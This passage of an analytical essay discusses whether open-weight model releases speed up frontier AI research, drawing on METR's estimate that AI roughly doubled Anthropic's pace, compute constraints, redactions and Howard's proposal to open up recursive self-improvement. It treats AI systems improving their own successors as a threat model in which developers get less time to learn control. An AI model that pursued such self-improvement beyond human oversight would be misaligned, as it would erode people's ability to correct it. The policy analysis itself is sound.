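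Everyone who uses such a model would still need chips to run the experiments. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Brinsa adds that an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. A laboratory with very few chips would soon have more ideas than it could test.

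### The computing power that weights don't supply

*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), a LessWrong post of 24 November 2026, argues that none of this is urgent. danielms is very worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, and wants governments to stop frontier development, but doesn't think this requires a ban on open weights. danielms says that current open models are not intelligent enough, and can't work for long enough, to start improving themselves, and that laboratories away from the frontier couldn't use them for that purpose either, because research and training take so much computing power. danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models, and discloses this at the top of the post.

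The computing power needed to train a frontier model is a large obstacle, as a rough calculation shows. Greenblatt, in a passage quoted in *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, speculates that Anthropic used around 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train Mythos. If an Nvidia H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, the 100 chips that Lambert thought were enough to run such a model would need nearly 800 years to train it. A company with 100,000 chips would need about nine and a half months.

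Computing power is also why Alexander worries less about openness than he did in 2016, when he pictured AI as an algorithm that could leak. He claims on Astral Codex Ten that people who download a model can't improve on it. That is too strong as a general rule, since Nvidia improved on Llama and thousands of people fine-tune open models. It is much closer to the truth about the frontier, because fine-tuning a copy of last year's model doesn't advance the frontier.

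In one sense, weights supply computing power, because they store the result of computing that somebody has already paid for. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by doing more post-training on the same base as GLM-5.2, and another company could try the same with the published weights. The weights can help more developers build models like GLM-5.3, but they don't provide the computing power to go far beyond it.

The objection is convincing for hobbyists, universities and most start-ups. It doesn't apply to the few companies that already have 100,000 chips but lack a good idea, and these are the companies most likely to advance the frontier. Whether a release would speed them up depends on whether it contains anything they don't already have.

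### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models are rarely more capable than the models the leading developers already have. Alexander puts the lag at about six months and says it has been stable for several years. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for hacking. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best models by about three months on average. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long ago a model first reached the best open model's score.

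Epoch AI's figure is more than a year old, and the lag in benchmark scores may be shorter than the lag in useful ability if open developers train harder for the tests. All the estimates put the best closed models ahead. As long as that is true, their developers can't get a better model by downloading an open one, though they may still find a useful method in the accompanying paper.

These comparisons also leave out unreleased models that the leading companies use internally. If a company's staff start using a model two months before its customers do, a six-month lag behind the public model is an eight-month lag behind the internal one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that the companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than the public does. The companies could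 therefore do more than the public with the same model weights.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, says the gap is narrowing, while danielms thinks it is probably widening. Both may be right, because Hedlin compares models that people can use and danielms compares open models with the laboratories' internal models. The answer also depends on whether the gap is measured in time or in progress. If the leaders start to progress twice as fast, a six-month lag contains as much progress as a one-year lag used to.

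This reply works only while the leading developers keep advancing. If governments stopped frontier development for a year, as danielms would like, open developers with enough chips could catch up, and their next release might be at the frontier. A pause wouldn't require banning existing open models, but it would have to cover anyone able to train the next ones.

### Two laboratories measure their own acceleration

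How much a research assistant could help depends on how much AI already speeds up the companies with the best assistants. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed attempt to measure that speedup. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR could not try the unreleased models itself.

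Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They meant improvement on tasks that someone can specify clearly and whose results can be checked. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the estimate depends a good deal on how one analyses it.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
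|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The drop to 1.4 has at least two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent improvement look too large, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or method, so the wider range in the second row better reflects how little can be concluded from the index.

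Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. When unreleased internal models are included, the jump looks more like a lasting change, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the increase by October 2026, but thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the largest factor. Explaining an earlier advance, Anthropic also said that the people involved had no significant help from the AI models of the time. That explanation is quoted in the same post as Greenblatt's guess about Mythos.

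One can use the 80 per cent figure to estimate how much the AI tools themselves sped up research. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so the tools made research roughly 1.7 times faster. With METR's lower and higher figures for the total, 1.3 and 3, the tools would have made research between 1.2 and 2.1 times faster. That range includes 1.5, which is close to the speed-up at which Greenblatt would oppose releasing a model, although his threshold concerns progress in algorithms and METR's figures concern test scores.

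Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up are unreliable. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People may do some tasks much faster and then spend the rest of the day waiting for chips or deciding what to try next.

Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from a private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, as Brinsa recounts, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already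 have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. DeepMind attributed an above-trend result for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and more investment in the organisation.

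A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, as quoted in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was describing AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. His claim is hard to reconcile with "no significant speed-up", but they could both be true. AI could do a large share of the work and help a company release models more often without making its capability index rise any faster, especially if advances become harder to find.

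The two laboratories may also differ because Anthropic uses AI better in its research or started from an unusually slow period. METR's report is better evidence about Anthropic than a company's statement about itself, because METR had extensive access and sole control of its conclusions. But the report covers only one company, and other laboratories with similar models might not double their pace.

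### If open models become as good at research

Suppose METR is right and an open model becomes as useful for research as the one that doubled Anthropic's pace. To see what would change, imagine that a leader doubles its pace today while a follower six months behind keeps the old pace. After a year, the leader has made 24 months of progress at the old rate. The follower has made 12, which brings it to the point the leader passed nine months earlier.

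Now suppose the follower downloads a research model after six months and doubles its pace from then on. At the end of the year, it is still six months behind. That is three months closer than it would have been without the release, but the leader has reached the same place. The release therefore has no effect on *C* unless the leader learns from the follower or hurries because of it. If the leader then stops for safety work, however, the release matters a great deal, because the follower can catch up in six months instead of the 18 it would have needed otherwise.

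DeepMind's October account implies a smaller effect. If Gemini 4 Argon has not significantly sped up research at Google, an open model of the same quality probably won't transform research elsewhere. A laboratory with few programmers might gain more from such a model than Google did, but the follower in the example would stay roughly where it was. The third route would then matter only with much better models.

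The leader's acceleration is more alarming than the follower's, and it can happen without anyone publishing anything. In the earlier example, with 60 months of capabilities work and 48 of safety work ahead, doubling the speed of both would cut the time left to react from 12 months to six. If only capabilities work went twice as fast, dangerous AI would arrive 18 months before the safety work was done. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two kinds of work, but Anthropic dropped the check halfway through.

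That supports danielms's priorities for now. A government that banned open weights but didn't restrict the leading closed companies would slow down companies that are months behind, while the largest source of acceleration continued inside the leaders. The same evidence only weakly supports the claim that releases are harmless, because a release can add to acceleration even when most of it comes from somewhere else.

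### Why a method can matter more than a model

A published method can help the leading laboratories even when it comes from one far behind them. A leader with a better model than GLM-5.3 has little use for GLM-5.3's weights, but it may not have thought of every technique Z.ai used. If one of those techniques works on larger models, the leader can add it to its own methods. The lag between open and closed models therefore protects well against acceleration through weights, but much less well against acceleration through methods.

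A shortage of chips limits what most people can do with published weights, but when a developer publishes a better way to train, the people with the most chips gain the most. If a new technique gets 20 per cent more out of every chip, a university with 100 chips gains the equivalent of 20 more, while a company with 500,000 gains the equivalent of 100,000 more.

In the running example, a technique that made capabilities work 3 per cent faster at every laboratory would shorten *C* from 60 months to about 58. This would cut the time left to react from 12 months to about 10, even if nobody published any weights. A published model that only brought a trailing laboratory from a year behind the leader to six months behind would leave the 12 months unchanged, though a careful leader would have less of that time to itself.

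A good technique can also improve several generations of models, so it stays useful longer than any one model. Few people in late 2026 would choose R1 over the newer open models, but laboratories still train models the way R1 was trained, on problems with checkable answers.

Developers often release weights and methods together, and someone can sometimes work out a method from the weights. The weights file shows the model's design and size, but not the training data, the order of the training stages or the experiments that failed. The developer can choose whether to include those in the paper. A developer that worries about acceleration but not misuse could therefore publish the weights of a model behind the frontier with a very short paper, while one that worries about misuse but not acceleration might publish the paper and withhold the weights.

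The developer can also choose which methods to publish. It could publish a better test for deception and withhold a cheaper way to train, which would speed up safety work without speeding up capabilities. The choice is often less clear in practice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, began largely as research on controlling AI and became one of the techniques that made chatbots useful enough to sell.

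Secrecy also has limits. OpenAI announced o1 without explaining how it trained the model, and DeepSeek published a comparable one about four months later. Just knowing that such a model was possible may have helped. Methods also spread when researchers change jobs, and several teams may have the same idea. Withholding a method usually delays its spread, and the delay helps only if people use the time well.

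### What Anthropic keeps back

Anthropic withheld most of METR's best evidence for this reason. It redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A rival that learned which parts of Anthropic's research were improving fastest would know where to put its own effort, though none of these details would help someone attack a hospital. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions with this argument and accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

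Members of the British Parliament asked about the redactions too. In a reply dated 4 December to the chair of a House of Commons committee, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to provide the full report or the missing information (White, 2026). White called the material "highly commercially sensitive" and said it could accelerate other developers. Withholding it may serve both the company and the public, but an outsider can't tell which interest led to any particular redaction.

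The argument that a release adds little would be relevant if rivals already knew what was in the missing passages. OpenAI and Google may well have found some of the same techniques, in which case publishing them would teach the leaders nothing. But showing this would require comparing several companies' secrets. Evidence about what a search engine can find or what hackers can already download is irrelevant to it.

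Arguments about defenders don't apply to the redactions either, since an estimate of Anthropic's algorithmic progress doesn't help a security team repair software. The safety argument does apply, because governments have to decide how urgently to prepare, and METR says the redactions leave the public relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". If officials prepared too slowly because they didn't believe METR, they would lose some of the time the redactions were meant to save.

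Even so, this is an argument for showing the evidence to people who can check it, not necessarily to the public. A government could appoint technical experts to read the full report under a duty of confidence. Mowshowitz, who would have liked fewer redactions, suggests that Congress see the whole report and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Either approach would help officials judge the pace without telling every laboratory how to match it.

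Preventing monopoly is a reason to publish, because secret methods help Anthropic stay ahead. Publication would let its competitors catch up, which might protect customers and spread political power. But they would catch up by moving faster, which the redactions are meant to prevent, so these benefits have to be weighed against the added acceleration.

Anthropic also limits the help that Claude Fable 5 gives other people with frontier AI research, while its own researchers can use its best models for the same work. The monopoly argument is stronger against this limit than against the redactions, because the limit slows everyone except Anthropic. It also hinders safety research, since some safety experiments look a lot like capabilities research. An open model without such limits would help both safety and capabilities researchers, and once one was good enough, Anthropic's limit would have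 little effect. The limit can therefore delay the spread of AI research tools by about as long as open models take to catch up with Fable 5.

### Howard's proposal to open up self-improvement

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, criticized this arrangement the day after Anthropic released Fable 5. Howard (2026) proposed that the laboratory with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else has access to it. He wrote that, "by definition", the frontier would then not advance and no laboratory would gain a dangerous amount of power. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite by using its best model for research while limiting others who try to do the same, which he described as sabotage.

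His rule would slow the leader down, but it would not stop the frontier from advancing. The company in second place could use the leader's model to build a better one. It would then become the leader and have to stop using its own model for research, and the next company could overtake it in the same way. How fast the frontier advanced would depend on how many companies had enough chips to do this.

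The proposal works better as a test of sincerity. A company that says self-improving AI is going too fast could start by not using its best model to speed up its own research. White's letter says that Anthropic has begun taking voluntary steps, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced one that resembles Howard's first condition. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. That is much less than Howard asked for, but Anthropic has a good reason not to go further alone, because its closed rivals would keep using their own models.

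Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, challenges Amodei in a similar way. He wants a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public, and he thinks this would slow development, presumably by reducing the profits that pay for it. But his law would exempt internal and research models, which is where METR's evidence suggests the acceleration is happening. It would also give companies a stronger reason to keep their best models for themselves.

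Howard doesn't want a slowdown. He added that people should open up recursive self-improvement and "democratize it as much as possible", and offered his rule only to those who say they want to slow it down. Those who reply by pointing to chips and lag accept that faster progress would be dangerous but argue that open models cause little of it. Howard rejects the premise that faster progress is dangerous. If he is right, acceleration is not a hazard that a release could make worse, and evidence that openness speeds up research would count in favour of openness.

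Howard disputes whether speed is the danger, so METR's figures and the history of R1, which are evidence about speed, cannot settle that disagreement. His argument is strong if the main threat is a small group that controls a powerful AI, since giving others the same abilities would make that group easier to resist. It is much weaker if nobody knows how to control such a system, because more people would be able to build one and there would be less time to learn how to control it.
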